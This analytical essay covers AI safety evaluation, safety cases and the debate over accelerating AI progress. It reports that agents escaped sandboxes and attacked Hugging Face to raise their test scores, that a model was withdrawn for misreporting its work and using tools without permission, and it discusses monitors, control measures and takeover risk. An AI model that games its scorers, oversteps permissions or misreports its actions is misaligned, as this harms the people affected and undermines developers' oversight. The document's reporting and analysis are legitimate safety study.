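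The Hugging Face agents knew they were being tested but behaved terribly, so evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. They thought constantly about the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. When a model knows it is being tested, the result depends on what it believes the examiner wants, and the developer may not know what the model believes.

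### Problems that tests have caught

Tests do sometimes prevent the release of a bad model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, because of problems its own researchers found. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose report thezvi quotes in the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

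This is good evidence that tests can work. The researchers caught a fault much subtler than a break-in, and the company gave up a product because of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played down the decision as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, that is mildly encouraging too, because routine checks are more useful than checks made only after a scandal.

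But it also shows how little anyone could predict. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to train a more deceptive model. It discovered that it had only after the model existed, and it hopes to get better results by training the same base model further. Catching one fault also doesn't reveal how many others the tests miss.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's staff know far more about the model than outsiders do, so their opinion deserves some weight, but the company has an interest in a low rating because it sells the model.

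According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's did. Those reports are compatible with the rating if a model can misbehave fairly often and still be unlikely to cause a disaster. The more important limitation for the second premise is that the rating applies to a finished model. OpenAI's next model after GPT-6 Astra turned out to be less aligned, so a good rating for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

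### Steam engines came before thermodynamics

Perhaps it is unreasonable to expect the theory to come before the technology. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but physicists didn't set out the laws of thermodynamics until the 1850s, partly by studying engines. By then people had used steam to drain mines, spin cotton and pull trains. If they had waited for the theory, it might have taken much longer to develop, because physicists would have had no engines to study.

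Early boilers often exploded. When the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi in 1865, more than a thousand people died. By then, thermodynamics could explain how much work an engine could get from heat, but not when a boiler's metal plates would give way. Boilers became safer through inspection, insurance and detailed rules about materials and construction, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code of 1914. Engineers wrote such rules largely by studying past failures.

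Aviation has a similar history. In early 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, then put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal split. They concluded that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin, and manufacturers designed later airliners accordingly. Someone who accepts this way of making progress could say that AI developers are doing what engineers have always done, and that they can learn from the Hugging Face incident as aircraft designers learned from the Comet crashes.

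The reply is that people can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it and keep control. The Comet crashes killed the people on board, but others could ground the fleet, examine the wreckage and build a better aircraft. Conjecture feared a failure that would kill everyone or leave people permanently without control.

The known failures of 2026 were survivable, but OpenAI may not deserve much credit for that. It didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. The damage seems to have stayed limited largely because the agents were only trying to get a good score. Some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Agents with the same skills and a more destructive aim could have done much more damage in that week.

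People could also study these failures, though less thoroughly than a plane crash. The agents wrote down most of their reasoning in plain words, which gave investigators better evidence than wreckage would. But the investigation had only three people, six days and a list of excluded questions, so it was a poor substitute for one by a national accident board. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in more depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR would like these investigations to explain what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them.

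Lessons from one model may also not hold for the next, because AI models are getting better at finding gaps. Metal fatigue doesn't change in this way, so what investigators learned about it from the Comet remained true of the next aircraft. OpenAI spent part of August strengthening its systems and paused some of its training for two weeks during that work. In September an agent still got through a gap in its internet restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot. That did far less harm than the July attack, but it was the same general kind of failure. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. This is a sensible way to keep up, although it can only reveal gaps that those models are able to find.

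The history of engineering is a good answer to anyone who says that developers must never build what they can't yet explain. Learning from failure has worked, and in 2026 it worked to some extent for AI. But developers can't use it to predict when failures will stop being survivable, and they need to know that if they are pushing current techniques to their limit as fast as possible.

### Safety cases as a weaker standard

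Nobody has said what a mature theory of AI would look like, so a rule to hold back until theory matures, though a natural response if the lack of theory is the problem, would have no clear end. Opponents of AI could always find a gap in the theory, which would turn the rule into a permanent ban. Companies could announce that their understanding was good enough, and nobody could use the rule to contradict them.

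It would help if developers wrote down, before a training run, which abilities the new model will have and how it will do on alignment tests, so that outsiders could compare the forecast with the result. A theory that had predicted GPT-6.1 Astra's two regressions would have earned some trust. Such forecasts would give theorists something definite to aim for, but they wouldn't settle when to proceed. A theory might predict ten harmless models correctly and then fail on the first dangerous one, because the earlier models lacked whatever makes that one dangerous.

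Alignment theory might not be enough. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. If they are right, we would need both a theory of what a model will try to do and a way for people to check it.

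A less demanding standard is to require an argument instead of a theory. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complications.

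Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and keep records of their actions that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also track how often models recognise a test, and set thresholds above which work cannot proceed. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each case, with any one of them able to veto the run. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

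Such a safety case might not have prevented the July attack, because it would have depended on the information its authors had. It would have had to state that agents in the sandbox couldn't reach the internet or each other, and what the internal team saw in late May would have disproved that. If the team's observation had reached whoever signed the document, the tests should have stopped. But the leaders dealing with the July break-in hadn't grasped what the agents were doing, and they might have signed in good faith.

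The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't cover how companies deploy models or the pretraining of larger ones, which is a large part of pushing current techniques to their limit. In his post on GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi praised the list as far better than existing practice. But he doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system, and he distrusted the habit of listing risks, presumably because the one that matters may be missing. He also wanted companies to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something stopped it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. That seems right, since an attempt that failed only because a safeguard blocked it is stronger evidence that the safeguard works than that the model is safe.

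OpenAI has since brought in outsiders to check some of its claims. In November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other research organisations. Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing claims that come close to being a safety case in miniature:

- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke it to try.
- It has not tried during internal use.
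- If it did, its reasoning would give it away.

Each of these claims could be shown to be false, which makes them better than a general assurance. But they all concern existing models, so someone would have to establish them again for each new one. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

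Altman and Brockman's later proposal would also require companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each capability threshold. To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. According to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the scores don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If developers relied on perplexity alone, a model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next threshold.

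## How far one developer's advance brings danger forward

If current techniques become catastrophic at some unknown level of capability, anyone who advances them brings forward the date they reach it. Bringing that date forward by a year is serious, but by a few hours probably isn't. In 2023 Conjecture and its critics disagreed about the size of this effect. They disputed whether someone else would soon have made the same advance, and whether a small early gain grows into a large one later.

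### Whether somebody else would have done it

Replaceability is the extent to which others would soon have done the same work if one developer had not. Christiano thought RLHF was highly replaceable. In early 2023, he believed that training a model to imitate good answers still worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that more people would have had a reason to try RLHF as it became more valuable. On his account, there was never a time when RLHF was worth a lot of money but nobody else would have pursued it.

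Conjecture replied that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning. Before ChatGPT, those researchers also faced little commercial pressure.

The history gives this reply some support. OpenAI finished its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019 and released GPT-3 in mid-2020, but ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. The commenter overlooked DeepMind, which described an RLHF-trained chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Sparrow paper, had earlier started OpenAI's team for this work. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed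 had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. The commenter answered that Schulman cared about safety too and so wasn't an independent example.

Nobody can know what would have happened in those years without Christiano's team, but the lack of an independent attempt suggests that research nobody is yet making money from is less replaceable than he thought. His argument became much stronger once ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product.

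The critic also remembered people defending RLHF research by saying it might not happen otherwise. They can't claim the benefits on that basis and then say that the harm would have happened anyway. Christiano said he had always expected somebody to do RLHF eventually, and that the value lay in starting sooner on the problems that came after it. That is consistent, but it means that the prospect of others doing the work later reduces its benefit as well as its harm. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's team gave both safety researchers and the companies a year's head start.

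### What ChatGPT was worth

The same critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano had made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Those two figures are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

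The estimates differed partly because Christiano gave RLHF much less credit for ChatGPT. In comparisons he had seen between two OpenAI models, the one trained with RLHF was only modestly better than the one trained on good examples. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how far models had come since GPT-3.

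In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and it insulted and threatened some of its users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. One reply was that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The Bing case is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about the training. But the commenter who made the guess also made a good point about the comparisons Christiano relied on, which is that a model's score on ordinary questions doesn't show how it will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a large company cares about that.

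The critic put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the $10 billion from ChatGPT would have added 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and partly because there was some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than that.

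So two people who had seemed far apart, one talking about billions of dollars and the other about a few days, ended up with guesses that differed by roughly a factor of five. Christiano also objected to such estimates in general, because people credit large effects to OpenAI's existence, GPT-3, better chips and decisions at Google, and these add up to more than the total change to be explained. The critic answered that ChatGPT was exceptional. Analysts at UBS had just estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any consumer application before it.

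Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, the public would have discovered how good these models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by no more than that. This is a fair reason to think the timing of ChatGPT's release mattered less. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was replaceable, because OpenAI also built GPT-4.

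### How long a method stays exclusive

Chain of thought raised the same problem. Conjecture believed a small circle had kept the method to itself for years, whereas Christiano thought people adopted it about when models became good enough to benefit. In January 2022, researchers at Google published the method and found that it helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. GPT-3, with 175 billion, had been available since mid-2020, so for about a year and a half the method could have been useful but wasn't widely known.

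The real delay was probably shorter. Christiano said that labs had often discussed the idea internally. In October 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions, and trained models to write out such solutions. This fits his account better than Conjecture's.

Conjecture was right about how important the technique would become. It expected laboratories to gain a good deal by training models to reason in writing. Christiano asked what these gains were supposed to be, since neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's programming model Codex used the method. OpenAI demonstrated them in September 2024 with o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It was far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. But by then everyone in the field had known about chain of thought for more than two and a half years, so secrecy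 can't explain the delay. Developers presumably needed better base models and time to work out the training.

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless previewed a similar model in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in DeepSeek's own tests. It also published R1's weights and described the training.

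Those gaps are shorter than OpenAI's true lead, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released o1. They also show how quickly a competitor can copy a method once it knows the method works. Without o1, DeepSeek might have taken much longer, although it was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in early 2024. When a company says "others would have done this within months", it should be estimating how long they would have taken without its example to follow.

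Leading companies were also close together in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares scores from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Arena's scale resembles the one used for chess, where a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the time. DeepSeek had 1,424, so Anthropic's model would get about 61 percent of the votes against it. These scores reflect votes on public models, and a company's lead in dangerous capabilities or unreleased models could be larger. The gap between the best closed model and the best one with published weights had grown from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent.

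Conjecture made a more ambitious argument that these short leads don't refute. It said the field didn't have to build large, general language models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn researchers' attention to scaling, and without those models, the field might have spent the decade on symbolic methods or on small networks that each solved part of a problem. If so, the people who choose a direction for the field are much harder to replace than those who make the next improvement within it. DeepSeek could follow OpenAI within months because both were already working on the same kind of system. Christiano thinks technology depends less on such accidents. Either way, the argument applies best to the work that established scaling and to any future method that would replace scaling.

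### Why an early gain does not compound into a larger one

A developer may make an advance that nobody else would have made for a while. Conjecture thought that making even small steps slightly earlier could have large effects, because progress is roughly exponential for long periods. It drew two rising curves, one starting a little above the other, and the higher curve crossed the line marking the first lethal AGI much sooner.

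Shah noted that the "small" increase on the graph brought catastrophe forward by between a third and a half of the remaining time. He wrote that an effect that large might require getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power. Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate that effects compound. Shah replied that with exponential growth, compounding does not change the date of catastrophe.

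He used the equation dC/dt = kC, in which capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself and k is a constant. To get from today's level C₀ to a dangerous level C\*, the field needs a time of

ln(C\*/C₀) / k.

If a developer suddenly raises capability by 25 percent, C₀ becomes 1.25 C₀ and the time falls by ln(1.25)/k. That is exactly how long the field would have taken to make the same gain. Neither the dangerous level nor the date of the jump appears in the result. Since the doubling time is ln(2)/k, the saving is also

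doubling time × log₂(1.25) ≈ doubling time × 0.32.

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has recently been doubling roughly every four months. A 25 percent gain in that length is about 0.32 of a doubling, so it saves about 1.3 months.

For example, suppose capability starts at 100 and the dangerous level is 1,600. That is four doublings away, so at four months per doubling the field gets there in 16 months. A jump from 100 to 125 today shortens that to 14.7 months. The same 25% jump a year from now would take capability from 800 to 1,000, and the field would still reach 1,600 14.7 months from today. Conjecture was right that the distance between the two curves grows, since an early jump of 25 points becomes a 200-point lead after a year. But the field is moving faster by then and covers those 200 points in the same 1.3 months.

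Conjecture's other example was a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which then grows at 20 percent a year. After ten years the investment would be worth about $12.4 billion, while investment attracted by a discovery at the end of the decade would have had no time to grow. Shah asked why progress should be measured in dollars and, more importantly, why the discovery would be worth the same amount early and late. If all investment grows at 20 percent, $2 billion today is the same share of the total as $12.4 billion in ten years. An early discovery has a larger effect only if it would add the same amount whenever it was made, and many AI discoveries don't work that way. Chain of thought, for example, did little for small models but a great deal for large ones.

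Shah's result doesn't depend on growth being exponential. As long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, a developer who jumps over part of the curve saves only the time it would have taken to climb that part. This is also true of the S-curve that Conjecture mentioned, on which progress eventually slows down.

### When the saving is smaller or larger

Progress also depends on things that take time however good today's models are. Christiano listed growing investment, better hardware, people training in the field and companies building products. Better AI can speed these up somewhat, but a student who starts a doctorate because of ChatGPT still needs several years to finish it. Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year.

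Suppose a milestone needs 100 units of research, and the field does 10 units in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth, because it keeps adding people and computers. A discovery in the first year that saves 5 units puts the field six months ahead at first. But the field reaches the milestone in the fourth year, when 5 units take only about three weeks, so the discovery brings the milestone forward by about three weeks. The lead shrinks over time, whereas Conjecture feared it would grow.

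A little evidence supports the other side. A commenter from AI Impacts described unpublished data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance didn't seem to change the proportional rate of later progress. That fits Shah's equation better than it fits the view that progress slows after a jump until the usual trend catches up. The commenter called the work very preliminary, with a small, probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics, so it shouldn't count for much.

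A gain can also bring danger forward by more than Shah's equation implies if it attracts people and money that wouldn't otherwise have come. It then raises the growth rate k as well as the current level C. If a spectacular demonstration permanently made progress 5 percent faster, a danger 16 months away would arrive about three weeks sooner, and one four years away would arrive 2.3 months sooner. In this case the timing of the demonstration does matter, because an earlier one gives the faster growth more time to add up.

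This is why the dispute about ChatGPT was mostly about investment. It is also the best version of Conjecture's argument about compounding, though investors might have arrived soon anyway. Christiano wanted to know how much investment ChatGPT had brought in and how much sooner it had come, because $10 billion that arrives six months early speeds up AI development much less than $10 billion that would otherwise never have come.

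### When AI systems do the research

Recursive self-improvement seems to bring compounding back, since each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next. Shah's rule, that a jump saves the time the field would have needed to make it, still holds if the speed of progress depends only on capability. But that time gets shorter as progress accelerates, so an early jump saves more time than a later one of the same percentage. Suppose each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, so that the field needs eight months, then four, then two. In the simplest equation with this pattern, dC/dt = kC², a 25 percent gain takes 40 percent of the current doubling time. A jump of that size would save 3.2 months at the start of the eight-month doubling and only 0.8 months at the start of the two-month one.

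In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether AI has reached that stage. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether this loop gets stronger or weaker with each round.

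They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The index rises by about 7 points when algorithms become three times as efficient, meaning that developers need a third of the computing power for the same result. Historically, each further tripling of efficiency has required three times as much research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points make AI research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

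To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had estimated in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself. They also think the effect of each point is growing.

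Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and its conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. They assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold should be higher.

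The survey is a weak point too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, though people may be no better at judging how much the tools speed them up or slow them down.

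Even a loop that starts to accelerate may not keep accelerating. Suppose a job has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The whole job then costs about half as much, and the other part limits any further savings. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts of growth because AI will probably help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check. Researchers might also run short of data, or of computing power for experiments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it.

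Outsiders can't see most of this. As Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself*, public tests measure what models can do but not how much they speed up the development of new ones. In September 2026 it published some internal figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously.

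The rise is striking, but these figures measure shares of work, not speed. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people still have to check its work. Anthropic also used Claude to make the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model judge how automated they were.

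Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety. For research led by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Safety research often needs less computing power, as the company says, so these figures understate the effort that goes into it. But they suggest that when AI speeds up research at Anthropic, most of the benefit goes to capability.

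For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that its competitors would take some time to discover on their own, which counts against any claim that its work is fully replaceable.

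### Many small accelerations

Conjecture also worried that if every alignment researcher excuses their own small acceleration, these add up, even if they don't compound. Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top 10. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by four days, together they brought it forward by more than a year.

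In the comments under Conjecture's post, Christiano estimated how much safety researchers could speed up capabilities. He assumed that they make up 1 to 10 percent of AI researchers and that their ordinary safety work advances capabilities a tenth as much as direct capability work would. They would then account for 0.1 to 1 percent of capability research, which over ten years would bring capabilities forward by between four days and five weeks. He also assumed that a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. The harm would then be 1 to 10 percent of the value of the safety work, and after further corrections he put it nearer 1 percent.

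He thought many people in the safety community would dispute the second assumption. Some seemed to believe that safety work advances capabilities as much as direct work does, or even ten times as much when the safety work is good. He agreed that if the figure were ten times, researchers should think hard about this effect when they choose projects. But he expected that avoiding 30 percent of possible safety topics would lose much more than 30 percent of the value, because researchers would crowd into the topics that remain.

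His calculation covers the side effects of safety research. He thought deliberate acceleration for the sake of safety was a much bigger issue, and the frontier companies do far more than 1 percent of the work. Adding up each company's separate effect can also greatly underestimate their combined effect. Suppose four companies find the same improvement within a month of each other. If only the first had held back, the world would have had the improvement a few weeks later at most. If only one of the others had held back, it would have come no later. If all four had held back, everyone would have had to wait for a fifth company, perhaps for years. Each company would be right that another would have made the improvement anyway, but only because the other three were going ahead.

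## The rebuttal that faster progress now means slower progress later

Speeding up AI today may still give the world more time later. If the field leaves some easy gains for a few years, people will probably make them quickly once AI is more profitable, when models are stronger and mistakes do more harm. Making those gains now should slow progress later, when time to prepare is most useful. Grace recorded this idea among the objections to slowing AI down, along with a slightly different one, that fast work makes progress smoother and that avoiding sudden jumps matters more than how long the whole process takes.

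Christiano gave the fullest version of this rebuttal in the comments under Conjecture's post. He called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He thought the open questions were how much slower, and how much more a later year is worth than a present one. He concluded that this effect offsets much of the apparent harm of speeding up AI, but not that speeding it up is good.

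His reason was that a clever new technique can make AI look a year more advanced overnight, but it doesn't speed up chip production or the training of doctoral students. Once the field has used up the technique, it has to wait for more chips and researchers.

### Unused ability and unused computing power

Models have a capability overhang when they could do more with better prompts or tools. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a July 2023 post, Christiano worried about such an overhang in agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he argued that if they spent only millions on the software that turns a model into an agent, a small extra investment in that software might suddenly make AI much more capable.

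A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use for AI but don't. It can grow while they do nothing, because chip makers keep improving their products for other customers. Suppose companies agree to train nothing larger than today's biggest model, which cost $100 million, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. After four years, the same money buys four times as much. If the agreement then collapses and someone spends $1 billion on the next model, it gets 40 times the computing power of the last one. Without the agreement, models might have reached that level through growth of about 2.5 times a year, and people would have seen each step.

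Shah thought such an overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. In the passage Conjecture quoted in its footnote, he compared it to the joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Part of the risk is that a dangerous model that appeared in a world full of spare chips could soon be running as a huge number of copies, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it.

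For similar reasons, Christiano thought it would be much better if the training run that produces transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society completely, cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion may well find ten times as much for its next run, but one that has spent $10 billion would need $100 billion for the same increase. Physical limits have the same effect. If companies buy every available AI chip today, they can train bigger models next year. Repeating that gain requires TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, to produce more of them, and repeating it again requires new factories.

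People use up a capability overhang by getting more out of existing models, and a compute overhang by training bigger ones. So an argument for better prompts and tools is not an argument for building a larger model, although companies that do both can easily use it as one.

### What a later year has to be worth

In Christiano's example, making AI look a year more advanced now brings powerful AI forward by only half a year. The world loses a year at today's level of capability and gets half a year back later. If a later year is worth two present ones, the loss and the gain are equal.

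The same reasoning works for other numbers. Suppose that each year of acceleration brings the danger forward by *s* years, so that 1 − *s* years come back later, and that a later year is worth *v* present ones. The trade breaks even when

(1 − s) × v = 1, or v = 1/(1 − s).

| Danger comes earlier by | Time that comes back | What a later year must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 years | 0.8 years | 1.25 present years |
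| 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 2 present years |
| 0.8 years | 0.2 years | 5 present years |
| 0.9 years | 0.1 years | 10 present years |
| 1 year | none | no value is high enough |

Nobody has measured either number. In July 2023 Christiano guessed that improving agents to gain a day of progress now would slow progress by half a day later, but he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. If a later day is worth two present ones, the low end is a net loss of one present day and the high end is a net gain of 0.8. So his range is too wide to show whether faster work on agents does good or harm.

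He thought later time was worth more mainly because safety researchers can learn more from systems that are close to being dangerous, and because governments respond to what AI can already do. One critic doubted that anybody would use the time well. They saw no workable plan for reacting to dangerous capabilities, and expected developers either to continue past the point of danger anyway or to slow down drastically and look for another approach. If developers continued, the time gained later would be worth very little.

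AI systems will be doing much of the research later, but Christiano thought this was no extra reason to value that time highly. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, a month of safety work then achieves what ten months achieve now. But capability research also speeds up tenfold, so a gain that takes the field a month to find at today's pace would take three days. Finding it early therefore adds only three days to the later period.

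### Some kinds of progress give no time back

Christiano added a footnote that limits the argument a good deal. If everything behind AI progress speeds up by one day, the danger arrives one day earlier, and no later slowdown makes up for it. So if speeding up some kinds of work is partly offset by slower progress later, speeding up other kinds must bring the danger forward by more than it seems to. He thought that software and spending on machine learning are probably partly offset, because people can easily expand neglected areas later. He thought that more and better chips have the opposite effect.

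A researcher who improves a prompt speeds up one neglected part of AI progress, while a frontier company hires researchers, improves algorithms, raises its spending and orders enough chips to help pay for new factories. The closer a company comes to speeding up every part at once, the less later progress slows to make up for it, and a company that pushes current techniques to their limit as fast as possible comes very close.

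The later slowdown also has to come at the right time. If companies buy up the available chips this year, progress may be slower next year while they wait for more, which is useful if next year is dangerous. If the danger is ten years away, time next year is hardly more valuable than time now, and the trade loses time for little in return. If the danger is only a year or two away, time now is already worth about as much as time later. The argument works best between these cases, when the present is still fairly safe and the slowdown comes close to the dangerous period.

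### Christiano's turning point

In early 2023, Christiano thought that faster progress had once been good but had probably become bad, on average, around GPT-3.

He imagined that someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early. The world might then have reached the level of early 2023 in about 2018, only about five years early, so slower progress after GPT-3 would have cancelled half of the acceleration. People would have had eight years between GPT-3 and those later models, whereas in reality they had less than three. He thought researchers would have done more good safety work in that time, and that further scaling would have been slower because the field had already made the easy gains.

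He later made the same argument using a hypothetical GPT-4 trained in 2012 for $250 million, by a larger research community with more computers of lower quality. Scaling up from there would soon have become too expensive for most organisations, and easier to regulate. AI would also already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, so a sudden burst of self-improvement might have been several times slower.

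One commenter doubted that an earlier warning would have helped, because people who learned about the risk in the past had responded by pushing capabilities even harder. This is a serious objection, since OpenAI's founders were worried about the dangers of AI when they started the company in 2015, and so were Anthropic's when they left OpenAI to start theirs. If GPT-3 had appeared in 2010, it might have led to eight years of safety research, or to several such companies a decade sooner.

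Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point, but put it at GPT-2 or whatever event made scaling the dominant approach. So by 2023 the two sides disagreed only about how harmful faster progress was.

He thought it fairly likely, though, that he would change his mind and decide that faster progress in 2023 had been good. That would happen if really good safety work turned out to begin only once people had systems in which they could study the risks, so that safety work in 2023 had made little difference. But if catastrophically risky AI came very soon, he said, progress in 2023 could prove significantly harmful.

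Events since then give the caveat some support. Investigators of the agents' attack on Hugging Face saw a kind of cooperation between misbehaving models that nobody could have studied in 2023. Perhaps it would have been worth giving up a few months in 2023 to have more time with such systems. But the same reasoning makes it a bad idea to give up months in 2026. If safety work becomes more valuable as models approach the dangerous level, a month now is worth far more than a month in 2023, and the later period that was supposed to be worth twice as much may be very short.

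### When closing an overhang is clearly good

The commenter from OpenAI who wanted more scrutiny of such arguments also gave two conditions under which closing an overhang would be obviously good. First, somebody must be extremely likely to close it eventually anyway. Second, closing it early must have no effect on capabilities beyond that point. The second condition fails if an impressive demonstration leads investors to spend more, or if researchers find further advances because they had longer to experiment.

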